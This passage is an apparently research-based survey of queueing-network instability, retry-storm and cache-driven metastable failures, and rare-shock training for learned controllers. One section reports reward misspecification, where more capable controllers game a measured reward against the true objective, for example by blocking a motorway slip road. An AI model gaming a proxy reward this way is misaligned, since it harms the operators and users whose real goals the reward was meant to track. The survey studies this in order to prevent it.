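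A short test can even make the unstable rule look better. Suppose each of the four queues starts with 10 jobs and the test lasts six units of time. Under the greedy rule, which serves exit jobs first, each station finishes its 10 exit jobs, for a total of 20. With entry jobs first, each station spends about 1.1 units clearing its entry queue and then finishes 1.5 exit jobs per unit, for a total of about 15 across both stations. The greedy rule finishes about a third more jobs because it serves those that are almost done, while the other rule prepares work for the next station. In the long run, however, the greedy rule completes 1.67 jobs per unit of time, while the other rule completes all 2 that arrive.

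Random variation also hides the growth. If service times are exponentially distributed, the backlog grows by an average of about 7 jobs over 20 units of time, with a standard deviation of about 9. The average growth exceeds two standard deviations only after about 130 units of time, by which point some 260 jobs have arrived.

### Other networks and other rules

The Lu–Kumar network, published in 1991, can build up an ever-growing backlog even though its arrival and service times are fixed, so randomness is not the cause. Every job visits station A, then B twice, then A again. A gives priority to jobs on their last visit, and B to jobs on their first visit there. While A works on last-stage jobs, it sends no new jobs to B, and while B works on its priority jobs, it sends nothing to A's last stage. The two priority stages therefore act as if they shared one server, called a virtual station.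 If jobs arrive at rate α and these stages take times m₂ (at B) and m₄ (at A), stability requires α(m₂ + m₄) < 1. B's priority jobs are not about to leave the network, so giving priority to completions is only one way to create the problem.

Zhao, Gurvich and Hasenbein (2023), in *A Hierarchical Approach to Robust Stability of Multiclass Queueing Networks*, simulated a network in which jobs pass through three stations twice. Every station was below full load and gave priority to one class of jobs. Individual queues rose and fell while the total backlog kept growing. In the long run, the stations can serve at most two of the three priority classes at once, so the network is stable only if α(m₂ + m₄ + m₆) < 2, where α is the arrival rate and m₂, m₄ and m₆ are the mean service times of those classes. No complete condition is known for networks of more than two stations. Below full load, any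 rule that keeps stations working whenever jobs are waiting is stable at a single station, or in a network where jobs never return to an earlier station.

Even serving jobs in order of arrival does not guarantee stability. *Instability of FIFO Queueing Networks* (Bramson, 1994) constructs two-station networks that are unstable below full load under first-in-first-out service. *Instability of LIFO Queueing Networks* (2021) does the same for last-in-first-out service.

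*Differentiable Discrete Event Simulation for Queuing Network Control* (2024) reports that the policies a learner tries during training often fail to stabilise the network, which stops the learner from improving. The paper identifies idling as a possible cause and forces the controller to be work-conserving. In its experiments, this made even an untrained controller stable. Work conservation removes one cause of instability but does not guarantee stability. The greedy rule in the Rybko–Stolyar network is also work-conserving, yet it can make the network unstable.

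### Q-learning with unlimited queues

A controller that learns while running a network has a further difficulty, because a growing backlog keeps taking it into states it has never seen. Ayesta, Foss and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *On the instability of local learning algorithms*, for methods they call local learning processes. Such a method stores a number for each action in each state and chooses an action using only the current state's numbers. After the system moves, the method updates only the number for the action it just took, based on the move and the numbers stored for the old and new states. Every state starts with the same numbers, and each action has some chance of being chosen on the first visit to a state.

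Basic Q-learning belongs to this class if it starts with the same values everywhere and its cost function is the change in the total number of waiting jobs. The class excludes neural networks that generalise from one queue length to another.

The theorem concerns two queues and two actions, "red" and "green". It assumes the following:

- While both queues hold jobs, the average change in their lengths depends on the action but not on how long the queues are.
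- A controller that always chose green would keep the system stable.
- The average movements under red and green have some direction in common, so they do not simply cancel.
- A sufficiently wide range of mixtures of red and green makes both queues grow.

Under these assumptions, if the probability of choosing red on a first visit falls within a certain range, every local learning process is unstable, whatever its update rule. From some starting states, the system has a positive chance of never returning to a given bounded region. As γ approaches 1, the discounted cost grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), whereas under green it stays bounded. The learner does not settle on green even though it is available in every state.

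In the load-balancing example, 1.5 jobs arrive per unit of time. While both queues hold jobs, queue 1 can finish 0.1 jobs per unit of time and queue 2 can finish 0.35. If either queue is empty, the other can finish 10.8. Red sends 45% of arrivals to queue 1, and both queues grow. Green sends 80% there, so queue 1 grows quickly but queue 2 slowly shrinks. Once queue 2 is empty, queue 1 drains at the fast rate, which keeps the system stable.

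While both queues hold jobs, the immediate cost doesn't help the learner choose between red and green, because both actions change the total backlog by the same amount on average. Green's advantage appears only when queue 2 is empty. Q-learning can pass this information back from state to state, but only through states it visits repeatedly. Meanwhile, the growing backlog takes the learner to new states, where it has only its starting values. These favour neither action, so it chooses red half of the time on a first visit, but queue 2 shrinks only if it chooses green more than about 90% of the time.

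In 1,000 simulated runs of 10,000 steps each, Ayesta and colleagues found that the average backlog kept growing under Q-learning but levelled off under green. The results looked the same with shrinking learning steps or with the total number of jobs as the cost, although the theorem does not cover those variants. All the runs used γ = 0.1, so the simulations alone cannot show that a farsighted learner would fail. The theorem does not depend on γ, because its proof relies on how the method stores and updates information. It does depend on the starting values, and Ayesta and colleagues conclude that a good starting policy is essential when the state space is infinite.

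### How exploration can mix two stable policies into an unstable one

The second example has a single server and two queues. The red action serves queue 1 and the green action serves queue 2. If one queue is empty, the server works much faster on the other under either action. Suppose one job arrives at each queue per unit of time, and the server finishes 1.1 jobs per unit of time while both queues hold jobs, or 20 if one is empty.

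A controller that always chooses green empties queue 2 regularly, because 1.1 is more than 1. Queue 2 is empty about 9% of the time, and the server then clears queue 1 at the fast rate. On average, queue 1 gets 1.8 units of service per arriving job, so both queues stay bounded. By symmetry, always choosing red works equally well.

If the controller picks red or green with equal probability at every step, each queue receives one job per unit of time but can finish only 0.55. Both queues grow, neither stays empty for long, and the server almost never works at the fast rate. Ayesta and colleagues connect this to Parrondo's paradox, in which combining two stable processes can produce an unstable one.

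Much less exploration is enough to make the network unstable. Suppose a Q-learner already prefers green in every state but explores in 10% of its decisions. Half of these exploratory choices are red, so it serves the wrong queue 5% of the time. Queue 2 is then empty only 4.3% of the time, queue 1 gets 0.91 units of service per arriving job, and queue 1's backlog grows for ever. The learned values are correct, and the instability comes entirely from exploration.

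Exploration can resemble a persistent routing error. Moyal and Perry (2019), in *Stability of Parallel Server Systems*, study a dispatcher that should send each job to the shortest queue but sometimes chooses a longer one. Suppose ten servers can each handle one job per unit of time, and nine jobs arrive per unit of time. If the dispatcher sends 12% of jobs to the longest queue, that queue receives 1.08 jobs per unit of time and can grow without limit. If the dispatcher instead chose servers uniformly at random, each would receive 0.9 jobs per unit of time and the system would be stable. Moyal and Perry prove that instability below full load is possible even if the dispatcher always uses an idle server when there is one.

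### Queues that each learn for themselves

In a large data centre, many routers may each learn where to send packets without central coordination. Palma Foster and Tardos (2026), in *Learning in Strategic Queuing with Geometric Recharge*, calculate how much spare capacity such a system needs. In their model, a packet arrives at queue i with probability λᵢ per step, and each queue that holds packets sends one to a server of its choice. Server j can hold one packet at a time, rejects any others, and finishes the packet it holds with probability μⱼ per step. A queue learns only whether the server accepted its packet.

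Each queue uses a no-regret learning algorithm. Over a long period, the algorithm gets almost as large a share of packets accepted as it would have by always using the best single server, given the recorded sequence of free and busy servers. This comparison is short-sighted because it takes that sequence as fixed, although a different choice would have changed which servers were free later.

Let λ_max be the highest arrival rate at any queue. Palma Foster and Tardos prove that the system is stable if

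total arrival rate < (1 − λ_max) × total service rate,

provided that each algorithm has low regret with high probability and not just on average. Capacity must therefore exceed arrivals by a factor of 1/(1 − λ_max). The factor is 1.11 if no queue receives more than 0.1 packets per step, 2 at 0.5 and 10 at 0.9. Earlier work had shown only that the factor at 0.5 was between 2 and 3.

The proof considers the least busy server over a long window. Let b be the fraction of steps in which it is busy. In the remaining steps it would have accepted a packet from any queue, so the no-regret property means that a queue with a long backlog must get at least 1 − b packets accepted per step. The longest queue therefore changes by at most λ_max − (1 − b) per step. Every server is busy at least a fraction b of the time, so the total backlog changes by at most Σλ − bΣμ. If b is small, the longest queue shrinks.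 If b is large, the servers finish many packets. Adding Σμ times the first bound to the second removes b and leaves

Σλ − (1 − λ_max)Σμ,

which is negative when the condition holds.

The extra capacity can be necessary even with a single queue. Suppose 0.5 packets arrive per step and there are 100 servers, each finishing a packet with probability 1/101 per step. Total capacity is 0.99, almost twice the arrival rate. If the queue chooses a server at random each time, half of the packets it sends reach a busy server, so the servers accept only 0.5 per step. That equals the arrival rate, so the system is unstable. No single server was free more often than the others, so the queue has no regret and no reason to change. Using the servers in rotation would give each one more time to finish and raise the acceptance rate to 0.63.

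Palma Foster and Tardos observed nearly this worst case when they ran EXP3, a standard no-regret algorithm, for 100 million steps with three servers. Its acceptance rate was 0.6062, almost exactly the lowest rate their theorem allows. They also prove that a single no-regret queue always achieves at least 77% of the best possible rate. This limits the loss, but the loss can still make a heavily loaded queue unstable.

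### What a finite buffer changes

The instability results assume that queues have unlimited room and that arrival and service rates stay constant. If every queue has a maximum length, the backlog is bounded under any policy, so the network counts as stable by definition. The shortage of capacity then appears as rejected jobs.

In the Rybko–Stolyar network, suppose that each entry queue has room for K jobs, where K is large. A swing that starts with K eastbound jobs lasts 1.5K units of time. The westbound entry queue fills after K units, and the network turns away the next 0.5K westbound jobs. The network therefore loses one sixth of all arrivals, however large K is. A bigger buffer only makes the swings longer, so jobs that get in wait longer.

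Q-learning also has better guarantees with finite buffers, because it can visit every state repeatedly when the number of states is finite. Under the usual conditions on exploration and learning steps, its values converge to the optimal values. But two queues with room for 1,000 jobs each have about a million states, and the queues may stay full for a long time before the learner has learned enough. Exploration also continues to reduce performance after learning. In the single-server example, a 10% exploration rate would keep queue 1 near its limit and cause it to reject about 9% of its jobs.

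In the model of Palma Foster and Tardos, queues have unlimited room and servers have limited room, but even a little room at the servers makes stability much easier to achieve. If servers could hold no packets between steps, a single queue would be stable only if some server could, on its own, process packets faster than they arrived. The queue with 100 slow servers would then be unstable under any rule, but with room for one packet at each server, simple rotation is enough to keep it stable. It is still an open question how much spare capacity no-regret learners need when servers have larger but finite buffers.

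## Why can a brief shock do damage that outlasts it?

The Rybko–Stolyar network can fail without any shock. Other systems run well until a few minutes of extra demand leave them degraded for hours after demand returns to normal. Engineers call this a metastable failure. The *trigger* is the shock that starts it. The *sustaining feedback* is a loop in which poor performance creates extra work or removes capacity, which keeps performance poor. The *threshold* is the backlog, or other measure of the system's state, beyond which this feedback outweighs recovery and the system settles into a degraded condition instead of returning to its healthy one. Road gridlock and some blackouts also outlast their triggers.

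Huang, Magnusson and colleagues collected 22 metastable failures from 11 organisations in *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022). According to the summary in *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), repeated requests sustained more than half of these failures, and at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud service over a decade were metastable.

### A retry storm in numbers

Suppose a server can finish 100 requests a second, normally receives 90, and serves them in order of arrival. A client that has waited 10 seconds times out and sends the same request once more. The server gets no signal that the client has timed out, so the abandoned request stays in the queue. Demand then rises to 150 requests a second for 30 seconds.

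| Seconds | New requests per second | Repeats per second | Queue at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 150 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 20–30 | 150 | 0 | 1,500 |
| 30–40 | 90 | 150 | 2,900 |
| 40–50 | 90 | 90 | 3,700 |
| 50–60 | 90 | 90 | 4,500 |

At second 20 the queue reaches 1,000 requests, or 10 seconds of work. Every request that arrives after that times out, and its repeat arrives 10 seconds later. The surge ends at second 30, but the load settles at 180 requests a second and the queue keeps growing. The server is fully busy and finishes 100 requests a second, more than before the surge, but every answer arrives after its client has stopped waiting.

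If the surge had ended at second 20, no request would have timed out and the queue would have cleared in 100 seconds. Without repeats, even the 30-second surge would have cleared in 150 seconds. Once clients start repeating requests, each request arrives twice, so the queue shrinks only if new requests fall below 50 a second. The server cannot recover at a load it handled easily before the surge.

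*RetryGuard* (2025) describes a simple rule that switches retries off when failures stay above a set level for several measurements. If an operator switched retries off at second 60, the load would fall back to 90, but the queue would take almost six more minutes to shrink to 1,000, and new requests would keep timing out until then.

### How higher utilisation lowers the threshold

The table compares the same server at different normal loads. It gives the smallest 60-second surge that makes requests time out when the queue starts empty, and the load that follows if the timeouts continue.

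| Normal load per second | Surge needed | Load with repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | +192% | 80 |
| 60 | +94% | 120 |
| 70 | +67% | 140 |
| 80 | +46% | 160 |
| 90 | +30% | 180 |

Raising the normal load from 60 to 90 gives 50% more output from the same server, but the surge it can withstand falls from 94% to 30%. The real difference is larger, because at a load of 60 the queue shrinks quickly after the surge and a few timeouts do not start a storm of repeated requests, whereas at 90 the queue has barely shrunk when the repeats arrive. Below 50, repeats cannot keep the server overloaded, so it recovers from a surge of any size.

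### Predicting which systems fail and for how long

*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) describes a server that can finish 10 requests a second and normally receives 9.5. Clients wait 9 seconds for a reply before retrying, up to three times. In a simulation, demand rose to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds, and the queue was still full 600 seconds after the surge ended.

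They model the server as a continuous-time Markov chain, which jumps between states at random times with rates that depend only on the current state. Each state is the number of requests at the server and the number waiting for a retry. Because this leaves out much detail, they adjust the arrival rate and timeout until the model matches simulations. For each state, they compute the average direction of change. Both numbers tend to fall when the queue is short and rise when it exceeds about 65 requests.

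Alvaro and colleagues varied one parameter at a time and found metastable behaviour in these ranges:

- arrival rates between 9 and 10.5 requests a second
- processing rates between 9.5 and 10.5 requests a second
- timeouts between 5 and 10 seconds
- queues with room for more than 90 requests

Ninety requests take 9 seconds to process, which is the same as the timeout. A server that never retries has no second condition, because its queue drains steadily unless demand exceeds capacity, in which case it grows.

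The model also predicts recovery time, the expected time to get from a full queue to a short one. The expected time from each state equals the average stay in that state plus the expected time from the next one, which gives a system of linear equations. Near metastability these equations become numerically unreliable, so Alvaro and colleagues also use the eigenvalues of the matrix of transition rates. A metastable system has a nonzero eigenvalue very close to zero, whose size is roughly one divided by the expected time to leave the less stable condition. In an example with two servers in series, the estimated time scale was 10⁷ seconds, or almost four months.

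Cutting arrivals from 9.5 to 8 a second quickly restored the single server. This small cut was probably enough because the queue holds at most 100 requests, so it never gets far past the threshold. In the retry storm above, where the queue has no limit, arrivals have to fall by almost half.

### Is overload the cause or a symptom?

In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) object to defining metastable failures as self-sustaining overload. They simulate a server that can handle 35 requests per step and receives 30, with clients that resend unanswered requests every four steps. A safe shock causes a temporary backlog and raises output for a while, because the server works through the extra demand, but an unsafe shock makes the backlog grow without limit.

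A *fault* is a cycle of components in which each one's attempt to stabilise itself can destabilise the next. For example, clients waiting for answers resend their requests, which lengthens the server's queue. The server then works through the old copies, which delays the answers further. The fault becomes a *failure* only if the order and timing of actions keep favouring the destabilising ones. Under certain assumptions, every metastable failure provably requires such a cycle, but a cycle need not lead to a failure.

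In the retry storm, original requests arrive at 90 a second, which is within capacity, so a server that handled them before any repeats would catch up without turning anyone away. Clients could also wait longer before each new attempt.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues' main example of a failure without the usual symptoms comes from a gaming platform. After some machines crashed, the remaining ones were too busy to send their regular status messages. The manager put them to sleep and woke replacements, but waking took longer than going to sleep. The replacements then faced too much work and missed their own messages, so the number of active machines kept oscillating. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove that, in their model, delaying the sleep commands until the replacements are running stops the cycle. Overload still contributes by causing the missed messages, but a monitor that checks only for long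 queues could overlook the failure.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues also criticise Markov models for having no memory. The model of Alvaro and colleagues includes the number of waiting retries but not their order in the queue, so it cannot represent a server that handles original requests first. This criticism is convincing where the order of service can change. But Farahbakhsh and colleagues define a failure as bad behaviour that recurs for ever, and an operator choosing a load still needs an estimate of recovery time, which this definition does not provide.

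### Language-model servers that lose their cache

AI agents send a language model the whole conversation again at every step. The server caches its work on the earlier text, so it normally processes only the new text. In *Bursts That Outlast Themselves*, Huang and Liu (2026) found that a typical step takes about 0.15 seconds to process when the earlier text is cached and about 2 seconds when it isn't. If the server slows down, sessions last longer and more of them compete for the cache. The server then discards cached work it will soon need, has to redo it, and slows down further.

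The test used 12 pairs of 90-minute runs, and both runs in a pair had the same regular sessions arriving at the same times. One run in each pair also received a five-minute burst that raised arrivals to 2.5 times normal. In nine pairs, only the run with the burst stayed degraded to the end. In two pairs both runs did, so random clusters of arrivals can also trigger lasting degradation. In the remaining pair, neither run stayed degraded. With caching switched off and a lower load, a burst left a backlog that then shrank, so the cache is part of the feedback that sustains the degradation.

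The cache gives the server extra capacity but also makes it fragile. Huang and Liu estimate that the server can handle about 0.05 sessions per second while the cache works. After a collapse, the backlog shrinks only if arrivals fall below roughly 0.010 to 0.014 sessions per second. The server could handle its normal load of 0.035 sessions per second before the burst, but that load was about three times too high for it to recover afterward.

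Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap*, explain the threshold with a simple equation for the number of active sessions N:

dN/dt = λ − D(N).

λ is the arrival rate and D(N) is the rate at which sessions finish. D rises with N while the cache can hold the sessions' text, then falls. A moderate λ therefore equals D at two values of N. The lower value is the healthy condition, to which the system returns after small disturbances, and the upper value is the threshold. Raising λ brings the two values closer together.

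In simulations, when a server was running at half the load that would overload it without a surge, a ten-minute surge had to add 300% to arrivals to cause lasting failure. Near the overload point, an increase of 50% was enough in one configuration and 25% in another. A real server recovered from a 33% surge within 20 minutes, but a 100% surge cut its useful throughput over the next hour from 138 sessions to 17. Before the surge, the part of the server that processes incoming text was using only a twelfth of its capacity.

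*Inside the Trap* (Valse and Jannesari, 2026) located the threshold by varying the size of a burst, with three runs at each size. The server recovered every time from bursts of 25 and 40 extra sessions and never from 60 or 100. At 50, one of the three runs stayed stuck. The paper also found that throughput during a collapse overstates the arrival rate at which the server can recover. A stuck server mostly serves sessions that are still short and take little work, so it finishes more of them than it could if it had to clear the whole backlog. Cutting arrivals to just below that throughput left all three test runs stuck.

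Limiting new arrivals often fails because the sessions already admitted keep competing for the cache. In Huang and Liu's tests, limiting arrivals restored 2 of 8 collapsed runs, while suspending some admitted sessions restored 7 of 7. Valse and Jannesari restored 9 of 9 by capping active sessions, though each paused session had to wait several minutes. The order of service also mattered. None of the 50 stuck runs that served requests in order of arrival recovered in about 100 hours of combined running time, but 4 of 9 recovered when the server favoured requests with more cached text.

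### What retries leave behind after cancellation

Cancelling abandoned requests could keep them from wasting capacity. Zhang and Wang (2026) tested this on three language models in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*. New requests arrived at 0.6 times capacity, except during a 107-second surge at 2.7 times capacity. Clients waited 120 seconds for a response and retried up to three times. Because each request could arrive four times, even the normal rate could produce a load of 2.4 times capacity.

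Without retries, every model recovered within 12 minutes of the surge. With retries and no cancellation, clients received none of the answers to requests sent in those 12 minutes. With cancellation, they received between 13% and 38% of the answers, but service did not recover in any run. Detailed traces of one model suggest that this was because the server kept starting requests too late to finish them. A typical retry waited almost 120 seconds and reached the processor less than half a second before its deadline. The server started work on it, cancelled it and moved on to another request that was about to expire. Between 79% and 85% of the server's work on incoming text went to requests that it later cancelled.

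The size of the surge mattered in the same way as in the retry storm. A surge to 1.5 times capacity left a backlog of 54 seconds, well below the 120-second timeout, and all three models recovered despite retries. At twice capacity, the backlog was 107 seconds and one of the three models failed to recover. At 2.7 times capacity, it was 182 seconds and none recovered.

Limiting retries to 10% of first attempts restored service, but clients received only about half of the answers to requests sent during the surge. Attaching each retry to the work already under way for the same request delivered all of the answers, though some were late. This worked only if the server did not immediately cancel that work. With a limit on outstanding work and cancellation switched on, service recovered when the server handled the newest requests first, but not when it handled them in order of arrival. This result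 supports Farahbakhsh and colleagues' argument about scheduling.

### Reacting to a surge or acting ahead of it

A controller can also add to the feedback. *The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (Sanabria, 2026) models a provider that switches users to a smaller, faster model when its servers are busy. The larger model can answer 30,000 requests a second, and a surge brings 33,300, so the queue grows by 3,300 a second. A reactive controller then moves everyone to the smaller model, which can answer 50,000. But 60% of its answers are unsatisfactory, and 80% of the dissatisfied users ask again, which adds 24,000 requests a second. Total demand is now 57,300, so the queue grows by 7,300 a second.

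The controller may also fail to switch back to the strong model after the surge. At the calm rate of 20,000 requests a second, the weaker model has about 2,300 requests in progress, compared with 2,000 for the strong one. A rule that restores the strong model when this number falls below 2,200 would therefore never restore it.

Suppose instead that 30% of requests are simple enough for the weaker model to answer well. Switching only these to it before the surge keeps the load at 2,940 of the 3,000 available slots, so no queue forms. In a simulated day based on Anthropic's models, a policy that planned ahead this way cost $9.4 million, compared with $992 million for the reactive rule. Most of the gap comes from a penalty for long queues, and Sanabria chose the size of that penalty. The planning policy also had a demand forecast and could treat groups of users differently, so the comparison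 does not isolate the benefit of acting early. In the simulation based on Kimi's models, where switching to a weaker model never helps, both policies cost the same.

### Why calm data give a learner no warning

None of these studies trained a controller by reinforcement learning. Most tested fixed rules or hand-designed controllers. Lu and colleagues use a trained model to predict session size but base decisions on rules. Sanabria computes the planning policy from a known model and then fits a decision tree to that policy. Any conclusions here about learned controllers are therefore inferred from how the reward depends on the system's state.

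Suppose a controller decides how much load to admit to the server in the retry storm, and its reward is the number of requests answered in time. In data from calm periods, raising the load from 60 to 90 raises the reward by 50% with no visible harm. At a load of 90, the reward is the same whether the queue holds 10 requests or 900, but it drops to zero once the queue passes 1,000. If the learner's data includes no queues above 1,000, it cannot estimate this loss from that data. If the reward counts all completed requests, including late ones, it rises from 90 to 100 during the failure.

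A penalty on waiting time would give some warning here, because waits lengthen before the first timeout. It would help less with the language-model servers, where Lu and colleagues found that utilisation, queue length and memory use looked healthy before the surge. A better signal is the ratio of text in active sessions to cache size. In one of Huang and Liu's pairs of runs, this ratio rose from about 0.6 before the burst to 1.4 soon after it, but never exceeded 0.83 in the run without a burst. A controller can learn to respond to this ratio only if its observations include it and its training includes some collapses.

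Long outages also make discounting more harmful. In the reserve example, if a shock at full load stops output for 600 steps instead of 20, the long-run switch point falls from 0.0125 to about 0.0004, or one shock per 2,400 steps of running. At γ = 0.99, the switch point falls only to 0.0025, because losses more than a few hundred steps away have almost no weight. If a shock arrives once per 1,000 steps of running, the discounted controller still chooses full load and averages 6.25 per step instead of 8. It would make the same choice even if the first shock stopped the system permanently.

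## Why do shocks catch a trained controller unprepared?

In the reserve example at p = 0.02, 82% of 10-step episodes contain no shock. Longer episodes help, since short ones also act as a form of discounting. But a learner still updates its policy from limited batches of experience, and a batch without a shock makes full load look better than it is.

### Too few shocks in the training data

Suppose again that the learner knows the value of the reserve and tries single steps at full load. Without discounting, each trial gains 2 and has a 2% chance of losing 160, for an average of −1.2. Many algorithms learn by policy gradient, which means they estimate from each batch of trials which small change to the policy would raise the return most, and then make it. With ten trials per batch, 82% of batches contain no shock and average +2, so they shift the policy towards full load. A batch with one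 shock averages −14 and shifts the policy towards keeping the reserve.

If updates were proportional to the estimate, the rare large corrections would outweigh the frequent small errors. But some widely used algorithms, such as TRPO, limit how far the policy can move in one update. About four in five updates would then move it towards full load, and the fifth would be too small to undo them. Larger batches reduce the problem slowly, and with 200 trials in each, the estimate still favours full load 24% of the time.

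*Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Paul, Osborne and Whiteson, 2018) reports such failures in simulated robots trained with TRPO. In one task, a running robot normally earned most at a speed of 2, but in 2% of episodes it could earn a large bonus at a speed of 4. TRPO ignored the bonus. In another task, a four-legged robot risked damage 5% of the time if it went faster than 2. Its expected return fell sharply after about 750 updates because it had learned to exceed that speed. A risk-averse method that learned only from the worst episodes in each batch failed in the same way, because it also sampled episodes at their natural frequency.

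Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, analyse the noise in gradient estimates. They assume that only a share ρ of the data carries useful information and that the rest adds noise of similar size. The variance of the gradient estimate is then at least 1/ρ times what it would be if the learner used only the informative data. At ρ = 0.02 the factor is 50, and in driving ρ may be one in a million.

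However, discarding calm data would not work in the reserve example. The calm steps contain the gain from running at full load, so a learner that ignored them would hold the reserve no matter how often shocks occurred. Liu and Feng also warn against training only on crashes, because a learner needs near misses to find out which actions prevent a crash.

### Simulating shocks more often

If a simulator lets engineers set the shock probability, they can raise it and correct for the change with importance sampling. Let p be the true probability and q the simulated one. The learner multiplies each outcome by a weight:

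- p/q if a shock occurred
- (1 − p)/(1 − q) if it did not

At p = 0.02 and q = 0.5, the weights are 0.04 for shock trials and 1.96 for the rest. A trial at full load yields −158 with a shock and +2 without one. After weighting, these become −6.32 and +3.92, which still average −1.2. The noise is much smaller. The table shows how many trials the learner needs before the average is two standard errors below zero.

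| Simulated shock probability q | Weighted result without a shock | Weighted result with a shock | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (true) | 2.00 | −158 | 1,394 |
| 0.2 | 2.45 | −15.8 | 148 |
| 0.5 | 3.92 | −6.3 | 73 |
| 0.62 | 5.16 | −5.1 | 69 |
| 0.99 | 196 | −3.2 | 1,091 |

Almost any substantial increase in q helps, but at q = 0.99 calm steps become rare and the noise returns. Leaving out the weights would be a worse mistake. At q = 0.5 the unweighted average is −78, so the learner would hold the reserve even if the true probability were 0.005, where full load is better.

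*Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) introduced an algorithm that finds a good q during training. It estimates how much shock steps and calm steps each contribute to the value of a state, then simulates shocks in proportion to their share. In the reserve example this gives q = 0.62, the best row in the table.

They tested the algorithm on a simulated telecommunications network linking ten cities. The network had no alternative routes, so any broken link cut off some traffic. Each link failed about once every four years, but the algorithm settled on a rate of about once every 54 days. It soon gave a stable estimate of the network's value, whereas an ordinary algorithm converged slowly and with much more noise. The algorithm only evaluated a fixed policy and did not look for a better one.

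*FIRE* (Siew, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to Q-learning, so that the controller could also learn what to do. The controller decides where to run a mobile user's service and whether to keep a backup on another server. A server fails in 1% of time steps. A backup uses storage at every step, so a controller that rarely encounters failures in training may learn not to keep one. With nine possible locations, the controller trained by importance sampling had higher costs in normal operation, but much lower costs during failures and lower costs overall.

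The comparison probably overstates the benefit of importance sampling. Siew and colleagues report that the ordinary Q-learners learned little more than a random policy and kept moving the service unnecessarily. Better tuning or longer training might have narrowed the gap.

Importance sampling has three main requirements. First, the engineers must know the true shock probability. If they assume p = 0.01 when it is really 0.02, the weighted average in the reserve example becomes +0.4 and the learner chooses full load, however many shocks it trains on. Second, the simulator must reproduce what a shock does. Third, the weights must not vary too much, and they can vary widely in methods that multiply the weights of all steps in an episode. At q = 0.5, a 20-step episode without a shock occurs about once in a million episodes and has a weight of about 700,000. One-step Q-learning avoids such large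 weights because it uses one step's weight at a time.

*When Machine Learning Meets Importance Sampling* (2025) traces the use of importance sampling in queueing to a 1989 paper by Parekh and Walrand. Evaluators also use it to search for shocks during testing, but *Importance Sampling-Guided Meta-Training for Intelligent Agents in Highly Interactive Environments* (2024) describes extending it from testing to training as a significant challenge. During training the policy keeps changing, and the most useful simulated shocks change with it. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026), which trains against worst-case disturbances, found that the weights could collapse to zero or become very large. Its training method therefore strengthens the disturbances gradually and caps some of the weights.

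Paul and colleagues avoid weights. After each update, they evaluate the new policy under the true probabilities and use the results to choose how often to simulate the rare event next. In the task with a 5% damage risk, their method simulated damage about half the time and learned to avoid it. Fixed rates between 30% and 70% eventually worked as well, though learning was slower at first. This agrees with the table, where the exact rate matters little within a broad range.

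### When the reward leaves out the damage

Training on more shocks does not help if the reward omits the harm they do. Suppose a monitoring system records output only while the service is running. In the reserve example, full load then averages 10 per recorded step and keeping a reserve averages 8, however often shocks occur. The controller therefore never switches to keeping a reserve, even if it maximises the long-run average and trains on millions of shocks.

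A reward can also count lost output but miss other losses. Suppose each step of an outage also carries a penalty of 5 for the operator. The true average at full load is then (10 − 100p)/(1 + 20p), and the switch point falls from 0.0125 to about 0.0077. Between these two values, a controller rewarded for throughput chooses full load although the operator would be better off with the reserve. At p = 0.01, choosing full load over the reserve raises the measured reward from 8 to 8.33 but lowers the operator's true result from 8 to 7.5.

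A more capable controller is more likely to find a policy that raises the measured reward at the expense of the true one. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this by varying the size of the controller's neural network, its training time and other aspects of its ability. More capable controllers often earned more of the measured reward and less of the true one. In a simulation of a motorway junction, the measured reward was average speed and the true objective was short journeys. A capable controller learned to block the slip road, which kept traffic on the motorway moving fast while the merging cars waited. In some cases the true reward dropped abruptly once ability passed a threshold.

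*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) explains that a measured reward usually looks reasonable because it correlates with the true objective under the existing policy. Training can move the system into states where this correlation breaks down. The paper proves that penalising the new policy for visiting different states from the existing one can limit the damage. In its experiments, this generally worked better than the usual method of penalising different actions. For a service cluster, the existing policy might keep utilisation at 60%. The penalty would discourage a move to 95%, where throughput is no longer a good guide to how the system will cope with a surge, but it would also discourage that move in cases where it is safe.

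### Deciding whether conditions have changed

When a shock arrives, a controller that could respond must first recognise it. A few busy minutes may be ordinary variation or the start of a surge. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. The standard method, CUSUM, keeps a running score of the evidence for a change:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + log(f₁(xₙ) / f₀(xₙ))).

Here f₀(x) is the probability of observation x under normal conditions and f₁(x) is its probability after the change. The score rises when an observation fits the changed conditions better than the normal ones, and falls when it fits them worse. It cannot fall below zero, so a long calm period does not delay the response to a later change. The detector raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold A.

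Suppose a shop's sales normally average 2 items a day, and demand may jump to an average of 4. If daily demand follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent random arrivals, a day with demand d adds 0.69d − 2 to the score. A day with 2 sales lowers the score by 0.61, unless the score is already close to zero. Four days with 4, 5, 3 and 6 sales raise it from 0 to about 4.5.

A threshold of A = log(1,000), or about 6.9, guarantees an average of at least 1,000 days between false alarms. The average delay after a real change is approximately

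log(time between false alarms) / I,

where I is the average evidence per observation after the change. In the shop I is 0.77 per day, so the delay is about 9 days. Reducing false alarms to one in a million days only doubles the delay to 18. A false alarm may cost little if the controller responds by starting a spare server, but more if it discards everything it has learned.

Even a short delay in detecting a shock can do serious damage. In the first section's web service example, demand exceeds capacity by 200 requests a second during the surge, so each 30 seconds of delay adds 6,000 requests to the backlog. In the reserve example, detection does not help, because a shock at full load stops output immediately.

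### Actions that hide a change

The evidence from each observation depends on what the controller does. If the shop stocks only 2 items each morning, it cannot tell a day with demand for 2 from a day with demand for 6. The average evidence then drops from 0.77 to 0.25 per day, and the detection delay grows from 9 days to 27. Low stock may still earn the most while demand is low, since unsold items cost money.

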